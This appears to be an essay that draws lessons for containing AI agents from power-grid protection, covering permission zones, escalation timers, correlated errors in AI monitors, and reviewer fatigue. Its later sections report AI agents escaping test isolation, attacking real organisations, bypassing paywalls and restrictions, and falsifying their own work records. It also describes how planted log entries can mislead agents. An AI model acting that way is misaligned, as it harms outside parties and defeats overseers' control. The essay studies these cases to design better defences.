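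Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it, with at most a marginal reduction when no attack was under way. A cruder defence that removed whole tools reduced usefulness more and stopped fewer attacks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some later models resist these attacks better without added defences. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent with it.

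*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on people writing correct and complete rules, and that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the update process to relax those rules. The solver can detect that a change would relax the rules, but this helps only if whoever approves the change recognises the attack.

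Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the rules, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who plants false entries in a log could make a healthy laptop appear infected, and the rules would allow the office agent to disconnect it. Similarly, a saturated current transformer can make a correctly wired relay trip a healthy line.

### When bad information crosses a boundary

An error can also spread from one zone to another through shared information, even if no agent exceeds its permissions. Suppose the office agent wrongly reports that the production orders are infected, and the factory agent responds by disconnecting controllers within its authority. A relay's trip can likewise overload lines outside its protection zone.

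Zhan and colleagues tested ways to contain such errors in a smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with a faulty entry, and the assistant used it to control a lamp. A separate program controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. Blocking the schedule was enough to contain the error if the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, blocking the schedule had no effect, and the assistant sent 13 more faulty commands to the lamp in each run.

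Blocking every device stopped those 13 commands, but it also stopped all 10 from the program that was not at fault. Airlock records what each agent has read, and it used those records to stop the 13 and let the 10 through. One version also stopped the assistant. Another removed only the assistant's access to the lamp and let it keep answering questions, but about 33 answers per run still relied on the faulty schedule.

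In the wider tests, the controls built into two existing agent frameworks either contained at most a third of the faults or saved at most 16 percent of the work from having to be redone. Airlock saved far more work, but its designers ran the tests. It acts only after an alert, relies on that alert to identify where the error started, and assumes that agents aren't trying to evade it.

Shi and colleagues describe a different approach, CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025. CaMeL works out the steps of a task from the user's trusted request, so data that arrives later can't change them. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and makes it less useful. CaMeL would also suit the office agent poorly, because that agent has to choose its next step based on logs that an attacker may have altered.

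### Limits by domain and levels of autonomy

A zone limits where an agent may act, and its level of autonomy determines how much it may do there without a person's approval. Zhang and colleagues treat these as separate choices. They list five levels of autonomy, not counting the option of using no agent. These range from an agent that only reads information, through one that gives advice, to one that acts by itself under supervision.

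In the company network, the office agent could disconnect laptops without asking, because an employee can manage without one for an hour. The factory agent could have a similar zone but would need a plant operator's approval to disconnect a controller, since stopping one mid-task might injure someone. The payment agent could disconnect one server without asking but would need approval before disconnecting the last working one.

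Lowering an agent's level of autonomy can't replace a zone. An agent that needs approval for every action but can reach all 480 machines could still disconnect the whole company if a tired employee approves one bad request. A zone limits the damage from that mistake, but it can't prevent a wrong decision inside it, so the factory needs both zones and limits on autonomy.

Zhang and colleagues would raise an agent's level only on evidence from rare conditions, because months of uneventful operation reveal little about how it handles an emergency. They would retest it whenever its tools or memory change, much as engineers should repeat a coordination study when a new plant connects. For agents at the higher levels, they recommend regular drills in which staff switch the agent off and take over its work, so that the staff don't lose the skill.

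### The case for broader authority

Zhang and colleagues also make the strongest argument against dividing an agent's work. When a grid operator's software finds no acceptable schedule for the power stations, the solution may depend on a repair crew's progress, the weather and the electricity market. An agent confined to the scheduling software has no information about any of these. It also has to turn its solution into switching orders and negotiate with other companies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that limits fixed in advance can't contain an agent that chooses its information, tools and partners as it works.

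*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that existing ways of delegating work to AI agents have a similar weakness, because they can't adapt to changing conditions or cope well with unexpected failures. It proposes a framework in which each decision to delegate also transfers authority and responsibility and sets clear boundaries.

An agent that could read all three segments' logs might detect the stolen session because one employee's account was active on an office laptop and a distant computer at the same time. It could then cancel the session everywhere. The three separate agents can each read only part of the evidence, and none of them controls the account.

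But this requires much more authority to observe than to act. The company could let a fourth agent read all the logs but take only one action, canceling login sessions. Remedial action schemes on the grid similarly monitor a wide area but can take only a few actions. The agent could still lock every employee out by mistake, so the company might also limit how many sessions it can cancel in an hour.

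Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent becomes more useful as it gathers information across security boundaries, but that each crossing may break the rules that keep the two sides separate. Each extra log the agent reads also gives an attacker another place to plant instructions.

Zhang and colleagues would authorise an agent to pursue a goal instead of authorising each action, but they would limit which problems it may work on, which constraints it may relax and what commitments it may make. They would also keep such agents out of the grid's fastest controls, including its relays, where engineers need behaviour they can test fully in advance.

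They haven't tested their claim that an agent that handles only part of the work is ineffective, and it seems too strong. The office agent can stop most infections by disconnecting laptops, even though it can't follow a stolen session. A company can start with narrow zones and add authority across them when a specific problem, such as a stolen session, requires it.

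## Deciding which AI system acts first and what backs it up

A zone limits which machines an agent may disconnect, but the agent can miss an attack, or its disconnect order can fail. Protection engineers prepare for such failures by ordering trips so that a larger one follows only if the fault continues. The company with three AI agents could do the same. The times and triggers below are invented, and nobody appears to have tested such a sequence.

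*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article on AI in software security, proposes an "action envelope", a set of reversible actions that an accountable person approves in advance and an automated system may then take without asking. Isolating a working machine belongs in the envelope only if the company has tested restoring it automatically. Otherwise, a person should approve each case.

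### From one laptop to the whole company

| Action | Trigger | Machines cut off | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one machine | The office agent detects an attack | 1 | A tested restore command |
| Isolate the office segment | After 60 seconds, a separate measurement shows that the attack continues | 400 | A person resets it |
| Disconnect the company | A person orders it, or two independent detectors agree | All 480, and the gateway | A person resets it |

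Isolation closes network connections but leaves the machines running, so a factory controller can finish its current task. The control server, which is ordinary software, runs the timer and takes the two larger steps. After either step, it acts like a lockout relay and blocks all reconnection until a person has looked for the cause and reset it.

The timer starts when the office agent orders a machine disconnected. It must also start when a decoy file changes and the agent has done nothing. Nobody has a reason to open a decoy file, so a change to one suggests an attack. Without this second trigger, an agent that missed an attack would also disable its own backup, as the shared relay did at Westwing.

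### Why the timer is 60 seconds

Suppose a network switch takes up to 15 seconds to close a laptop's connection and reports the traffic on that connection every 20 seconds. The report that covers the moment of closing still includes earlier traffic. The control server has to wait for the next one:

minimum wait = 15 + 2 × 20 = 55 seconds

The remaining 5 seconds are a margin. If the timer were 30 seconds and the switch took the full 15, the latest report would always include traffic from before the connection closed. The control server would then isolate 400 computers because of an attack the agent had already contained.

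A longer wait also gives the infection more time to spread. If the number of infected computers doubles every 20 seconds, one becomes eight after a minute and 64 after two. If eight is too many, the company should speed up the reports before it shortens the timer. With a report every 5 seconds, the minimum wait is 25 seconds.

### When two agents act together

The gateway is in both the office and factory zones, so one attack can trigger both agents. If both send a command to disconnect the gateway, the duplicate does no harm. But one agent can react to what the other has done. If the office agent disconnects the gateway and production orders stop arriving, the factory agent might treat the interruption as an attack and ask the plant operator to stop all 60 controllers.

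The control server can prevent an unnecessary factory stop by sending a message that the gateway is off on purpose, much as one relay blocks another from tripping. If the message is lost, the factory may still stop.

Agents that read the same log should count as one detector. If the company counted the two agents as independent detectors, a false alarm could do far more damage. An attacker could plant one entry in the gateway's log, both agents would read it, and their agreement would disconnect all 480 machines.

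### Measuring whether the first action worked

Breaker-failure protection works because it relies on a separate current measurement, not on the relay's own report. Likewise, an agent's message that it has disconnected a laptop isn't enough to stop the timer. The network switch's traffic count is better evidence, provided the agent can't alter it.

That count shows only whether the laptop is disconnected. If the attacker has stolen a login session, the attack continues even after the laptop's traffic falls to zero. The company therefore also needs to measure the attack's effects, such as changes to decoy files or unusual use of an employee's account. Even these measurements are less dependable than measuring current in a power grid, because a short circuit draws current for as long as it lasts, while an attacker can do nothing for a week and then start again.

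Failures are even harder to measure in an agent that writes software or reports. A program can pass every available test and still be wrong, and in that case no signal starts the backup. Companies often use a second AI model to check the first one's work, which helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

### Whether two models fail independently

Suppose two AI detectors each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss the same attack 1 percent of the time. But suppose a fifth of attacks are hard, and each detector misses 42 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. Each still misses 10 percent overall, but the share that both miss is:

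0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 3.6 percent

The detectors fail together 3.6 times as often as independent ones would, because the same attacks are hard for them to detect. Ghanem proposes measuring a similar ratio with planted flaws and repeating the measurement whenever either model changes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so their metric, CAPA, corrects for that:

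CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA of 0 means two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. For example, two models might each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer 80 percent of the time. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.653, so CAPA is 0.42. The full metric also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

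Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another test, nine models judged written answers without seeing the correct ones, and they gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. After controlling for the accuracy of the models being judged, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

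*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses existing results from two public leaderboards to examine how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

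Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. But accurate models also agreed more often even when they shared neither. The random baseline probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone.

Neither study tested attack detection, and agreement on a wrong answer doesn't show how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent, while about 2.3 percent would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Because this is based on only 17 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Voting can't correct these failures, because none of the models gave the right answer.

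A majority vote can also discard right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

A second model from another company may still fail in the same cases as the first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls labels such as the company's name weak proxies for independence and recommends comparing how the models behave.

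### The case for different models and simple limits

A backup can still be useful if its failures are correlated with the first system's. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote versions of the same missile-launch program. Their versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. This time, AI coding agents using various models and three programming languages produced 48 acceptable versions, and Ron and colleagues ran each on a million random inputs.

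Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. But a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

The Colombian result looks worse partly because it compares voting with the best model, while Ron and colleagues compare voting with the average version. A company that doesn't know which model works best against the attacks it faces may gain from using several, but if it does know, adding weaker models could make its decisions worse.

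Fixed, rule-based checks share no training with AI systems. Ghanem prefers them wherever they exist and thinks their weakness is limited coverage, not a lack of independence. For example, a decoy-file alarm can detect malware that encrypts every file it finds, but it misses a thief who copies one payroll file.

The control server could also refuse to isolate more than ten machines in ten minutes on one agent's orders. It doesn't have to detect an attack to enforce that limit. But the limit could block a correct response to a fast infection, so the server should send the eleventh request to a person.

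One AI detector and the decoy-file alarm make a better pair than two AI detectors for deciding whether to disconnect the whole company. A planted log entry might fool the AI model, but it wouldn't change a decoy file. An attacker who wanted to cause a shutdown could still plant the entry and change a file, so the company might require changes to decoy files in two segments.

### How well people handle escalated decisions

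Sending every doubtful case to a person would avoid relying on a second model, but people are poor at reviewing a long series of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic also tested how often people stop dangerous commands. According to the blog Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent, while an automatic classifier stopped 89 percent. The rate for people fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support making automatic review the default, so independent tests would be useful.

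Experienced users can also miss errors when they have time to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent on short programming tasks. Some of its programs contained a defect that the visible checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79 percent of the tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

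Most participants checked the program, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the defect, such as running the supplied example again. In five tasks they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. Stronger Python programmers did somewhat better, but how often people used AI agents made no difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

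In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests. When the system escalated 64 percent of actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated everything, 57 percent got through. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires, so the simulation shows how extra requests could reduce safety, but not how many a real person can handle.

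The company should therefore let the office agent isolate single laptops without asking and save people's attention for larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after a person makes an explicit, recorded decision.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that people agree with an AI system more often if they learn its decision before forming their own. The control server could therefore show reviewers the traffic counts and decoy-file alarms first, and the agent's recommendation only after they have recorded a judgement. Real cases would be rare, so planting test faults among them, as Ghanem proposes, would give reviewers practice and show how many of those faults they catch.

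### When nobody answers

Suppose the control server isolates the office at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and then requests permission to disconnect the whole company. Help Net Security's *The weekend is prime time for ransomware* (2025) reports a survey in which 78 percent of respondents cut their security centre's staffing by at least half on weekends and holidays, and 6 percent left it empty. Attackers are often active then. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) describes the security company Sophos's analysis of 661 cases.

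If silence counts as approval, the person is no safeguard. If it counts as refusal, an attack that has spread beyond the office can continue unless two independent detectors agree. The company can reduce this risk by calling a second person after ten minutes and approving a narrower step in advance, such as closing the link between the office and the payment servers.

A company that lets its detectors trigger a lockout also needs someone on call who can inspect the network and reset the lockout. If two detectors wrongly disconnect the company at 2 a.m. on Saturday and nobody can reset the lockout until 8 a.m. on Monday, the factory receives no new orders for 54 hours. An automatic reset after an hour would shorten that outage, but after a real attack it could reconnect the attacker.

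### Restoring an agent's access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. In 2026, OpenAI paused access to the model and then restored it.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from these incidents, trained the model further and gave users a better view of its work. The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can lead to a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

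OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low severity. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, it had observed no serious circumvention.

The pause resembles a lockout because a person decides when work resumes. In its account, OpenAI doesn't give a catch rate or say whether the monitor uses a model similar to the one it reviews. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. Users who get too many false alarms could start resuming every paused session without checking it.

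## Testing the comparison between relays and AI systems

The best evidence on the comparison comes from limits that companies and governments set for other reasons, and AI agents crossed many of those limits in 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

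### Agents that find new routes

A relay can't widen its own protection zone. A flaw in its wiring has no effect until a fault happens to expose it. An AI agent with a difficult task, however, may try one route after another, including some that its designers didn't know existed.

The largest known case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents joined even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

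The more agents there are, the more likely it is that at least one will find a gap in a boundary. If each of 1,200 independent agents has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. If the agents can communicate, one that finds the gap can tell the others, whereas a relay can't pass a hidden failure on to other relays.

Other agents crossed boundaries that had been stated but not enforced. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude models were told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly treating them as part of the exercise. According to Associated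 Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Meta disclosed a similar case a few days later, and Irregular said it involved the same problem. A problem with one firm's test environment had affected two developers, much as one small relay at Westwing disabled two kinds of protection.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking exercise in which some agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. No agent escaped from the test environment, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

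In October, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the agents tried to get into the real website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory Labs moved the test to a copy of the site, but some agents returned to the original and got past several more restrictions. The company identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI hasn't independently verified this. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted it should have asked Epoch AI's permission first and used more safeguards.

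| Incident | State of the boundary | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Isolation that agents overcame | About 700 agents in the attack |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Left open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 test runs, three organisations |
| AISI, July | Internet access allowed on purpose | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Trajectory Labs, October | Restrictions that agents overcame repeatedly | About 40 agents at first, with 36,411 requests in three hours |

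The second and third rows don't count much against the comparison. An engineer who wires a relay to the wrong breaker also gives the relay authority that nobody intended, and the remedy is to test the wiring. Anthropic says checking every internet path before the tests could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. A manager at the security company Forescout writes in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* that the instructions described one set of boundaries "while the technology enforced another".

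The first and last rows are a more serious problem. Protection engineers mostly plan for parts that fail by chance, so they can accept a weakness that a fault would expose once in a century. A persistent agent may find the same weakness on its first day. A company can respond by removing a connection instead of guarding it, and by having people try to break out of the agent's environment before running the agent there.

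The number of times an agent tries can also be limited. A recloser makes a fixed number of attempts and then locks out, whereas Trajectory Labs had told its agents never to stop. Many of the agents in OpenAI's test had also received impossible tasks, though by accident, and AISI's instructions sometimes wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. An agent should therefore have an acceptable way to report failure. That wouldn't have prevented every violation, because some of AISI's agents took actions they weren't permitted to take even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

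### Whether an agent will respect its limits

Developers could try to train agents not to look for gaps at all. Anthropic's incidents give some reason to hope this could work. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. The newest of the three models, an internal one, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic says it had already gone further than it should have. The three situations differed, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the pattern.

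AISI later found the opposite trend in OpenAI's models. In simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and Astra may have recognised the simulation. However, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes broke an explicit rule, attacking even after the instructions said that anything not listed was off limits.

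OpenAI then scrapped the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty as finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness".

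Protection engineers face a similar trade-off between dependability and security. But they can calculate a relay's reach at a given setting, and nobody can do that for a model's willingness to stop. AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

Agents have also ignored limits outside hacking tests. In October, Claude got past a paywall to reach vote counts in the US state of Georgia while working on an internal statistics project at Anthropic. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* quotes Anthropic as saying that nobody had asked Claude to do this. The counts were totals, and Claude didn't open individual voters' records or change anything.

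### Harm that nobody measures in time

A short circuit usually causes a large current or a low voltage, which a relay can detect within a cycle. Harm from an AI agent may leave no such sign. Anthropic did not find its earliest incident, from April, until 24 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. At AISI, the unauthorised activity began on 25 July and set off an alert on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour, but the alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had been watching the exercise itself.

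The agent may also interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own work. About 7 percent of the evaluated records contained false entries, all on a small scale.

Relays don't always get a clear signal either. An inverter's fault current can be close to its load current, and engineers then measure something else or accept that a certain relay can't provide backup. A company can follow the same rule and give an agent automatic authority only where something outside the agent's control can measure the result. The condition is:

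time to notice + time to stop < time until the harm is done

A protection engineer has little control over the right-hand side, because the fault starts doing damage at once, but a company often can control it. Suppose a monitor needs four minutes to recognise a harmful email and one minute to cancel it. If the mail server holds every message from the agent for ten minutes, the monitor has five minutes to spare.

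A check by the recipient can have the same effect. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. The Associated Press reports that the tip was marked as spam before it reached the police. Holding actions back doesn't suit urgent work, such as stopping a fast infection, so the company needs a direct measurement in those cases. If it has neither a measurement nor time to wait, a person should approve the action first.

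### Working without a complete map

A protection engineer can place imaginary faults all over a one-line diagram and check which breakers open. Software has no equivalent diagram that everyone accepts. OpenAI's agents had a connection to one another that their designers hadn't allowed for. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Mint describes another Anthropic test, in which an unreleased model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version wasn't available, the model submitted the real form on the real website.

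Grid maps have errors too, such as the wrong generator limits in PacifiCorp's program before the Wyoming outage. But a wrong limit on a diagram is easier to find than a connection that isn't on the diagram.

The best reply is to reduce the area that has to be mapped. If the office agent's requests can reach only the control server, and that server accepts only a short list of commands, the company can check that one connection thoroughly instead of mapping the internet. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its hacking exercises. It could, for example, let agents download tools only from a few approved sources, though this would make the exercises somewhat less realistic.

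A list of the servers an agent can reach doesn't show how far its effects on people extend. An agent that may write to customers can affect whatever those customers do next. A company can limit whom the agent writes to and how often, but it can't draw a boundary around the effects of a persuasive message.

### Harmful combinations of permitted steps

The left busbar's relay in the earlier example controls four breakers, so it can leave them in only 16 combinations of open and closed, and an engineer can study them all. An agent that takes ten steps and chooses one of 20 tools at each has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about ten trillion. That is too many to test, even without counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

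Some of those sequences do harm even though every step is allowed. Suppose an agent may read the payroll file to answer employees' questions and may also email suppliers. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent send everyone's salary to a supplier. AISI's agents likewise had internet access for a legitimate purpose and used it for something else.

Engineers met a smaller version of this problem in 2011, when two protection schemes that each worked as designed helped black out San Diego. They responded by studying the schemes together. But a company facing ten trillion possible sequences of steps needs rules that hold in any order. For example, the control server could withdraw the agent's access to email as soon as the agent opens the payroll file. The limit of ten isolated machines in ten minutes also applies regardless of order.

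Such rules cover only the combinations that someone has thought of. A monitor that reviews whole sequences, like the one OpenAI added to its long-running model, may catch others, but it brings back the problem of two AI systems making the same mistakes. The comparison is therefore strongest for agents with few tools and simple commands. It is much weaker for an agent with a general-purpose programming tool, because one permitted action can contain almost any other.

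### Limiting effects as well as permissions

Even a perfectly enforced list of permissions doesn't limit the consequences of the actions it allows. On the grid, a correct trip can overload lines that the relay does not control. In Anthropic's tests, harmful software that Mythos 5 published online ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that the model didn't know existed, and it gave the model access to more of that company's systems.

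In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how to limit what very capable AI systems do. He distinguished oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next; and sovereigns, which pursue broad goals without waiting for commands. People act on an oracle's answers, so even this seemingly safest type carries some risk. A genie could show its user the likely results of a command and ask for confirmation, but Bostrom pointed out that a sovereign could do this too. He thought the difference between the two was smaller than it first appears.

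Relays fit this scheme awkwardly. A relay acts for decades without a new command, as a sovereign would, but it has one narrow purpose and can only open the breakers wired to it. The office agent similarly has standing permission to act, which is tolerable because it can do so little.

Bostrom also discussed "domesticity", which means giving an AI system limited goals, so that it tries to have little effect beyond its task. A domesticated agent would have no reason to attempt the actions that a permission system blocks, or to look for gaps in that system. However, it is difficult to define "little effect" precisely enough for a machine.

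Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein tried to do so in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). They subtract a penalty from the AI system's ordinary goal:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures how much the system changes the world, and μ determines how heavily that change counts. The system chooses whatever gives the highest U.

Suppose the office agent can isolate one laptop and save seven computers from infection, or isolate all 400 and save eight. Each option scores u − μR, where u is the number of computers saved and R is the number isolated. If μ is 0.1, isolating one laptop scores 6.9, isolating all 400 scores −32, and doing nothing scores zero, so the agent isolates one laptop. It would isolate all 400 to save one more computer if μ were below about 0.0025, and do nothing if μ were above 7. The company has to set μ between these two values, and the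 range will be different for the next attack.

Counting isolated machines is also too narrow, because the agent could do any other kind of damage without a penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein consider comparing the world where the system is switched on with the world where it never was, using a vast list of measurements such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. It would be hard for a system to change the world greatly and leave so many unrelated things unchanged. But small actions also have large and unpredictable effects on things like the weather, so the method has to compare probable outcomes, not exact ones.

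A broad measure then penalises the office agent for succeeding. Seven more computers would have been infected without it, so saving them counts as a change to the world. An agent acting only to reduce R might even let them be infected later, after receiving credit for saving them.

Several systems can also have a large combined effect when each one's effect is small. Armstrong and Levinstein use this deliberately in an example where two AI systems aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate and calculates its impact as if the other's will be wrong, so each expects to change almost nothing, yet together they deflect the asteroid. The same reasoning could excuse each of 700 agents for making a small contribution to an attack, much as one small data centre can disconnect harmlessly but 100 disconnecting at once can cause harm.

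There is no agreed way to calculate R for an agent on the open internet. A cruder method is based on the test for a limited-impact remedial action scheme. The company assumes that the office agent wrongly uses every permission it has, at the worst possible moment. If the result is 400 disconnected computers and a lost working day, and the company can tolerate that, it doesn't need to predict the agent's reasoning. This test bounds the effects only as far as the company can trace them, and the map it needs to trace them is missing.

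### Which tasks and agents fit the comparison

The replies to these objections depend on the task. The table applies them to five examples, and the last column is an untested judgement.

| Task | Can the company list the actions? | Can it measure the result quickly? | Can it undo them? | How well the relay comparison fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating an office laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Well |
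| Stopping a factory controller | Yes | Yes | Not always | Well, if a person approves |
| Cancelling login sessions | Yes | Partly | Yes | Fairly well, with a limit on the number |
| Changing software that customers use | Partly | Often not | Sometimes | Poorly, unless a person reviews each change |
| Research on the open internet | No | No | Often not | Poorly |

Whether a fixed boundary is adequate depends on the agent's capability as much as on its task. A weaker agent's mistakes are more like random equipment failures, which fixed boundaries handle well. A stronger agent can do the same task better but is also more likely to find a gap in the boundary, so a boundary that was adequate for one model may not be for its successor. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

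A company that installs a stronger model should test the boundary again, even if the agent's task and permissions haven't changed. If the new model can find flaws that the company's own testers miss, passing the test no longer shows that the boundary will hold. In that case, the agent should have no connection to any system the company couldn't accept losing.
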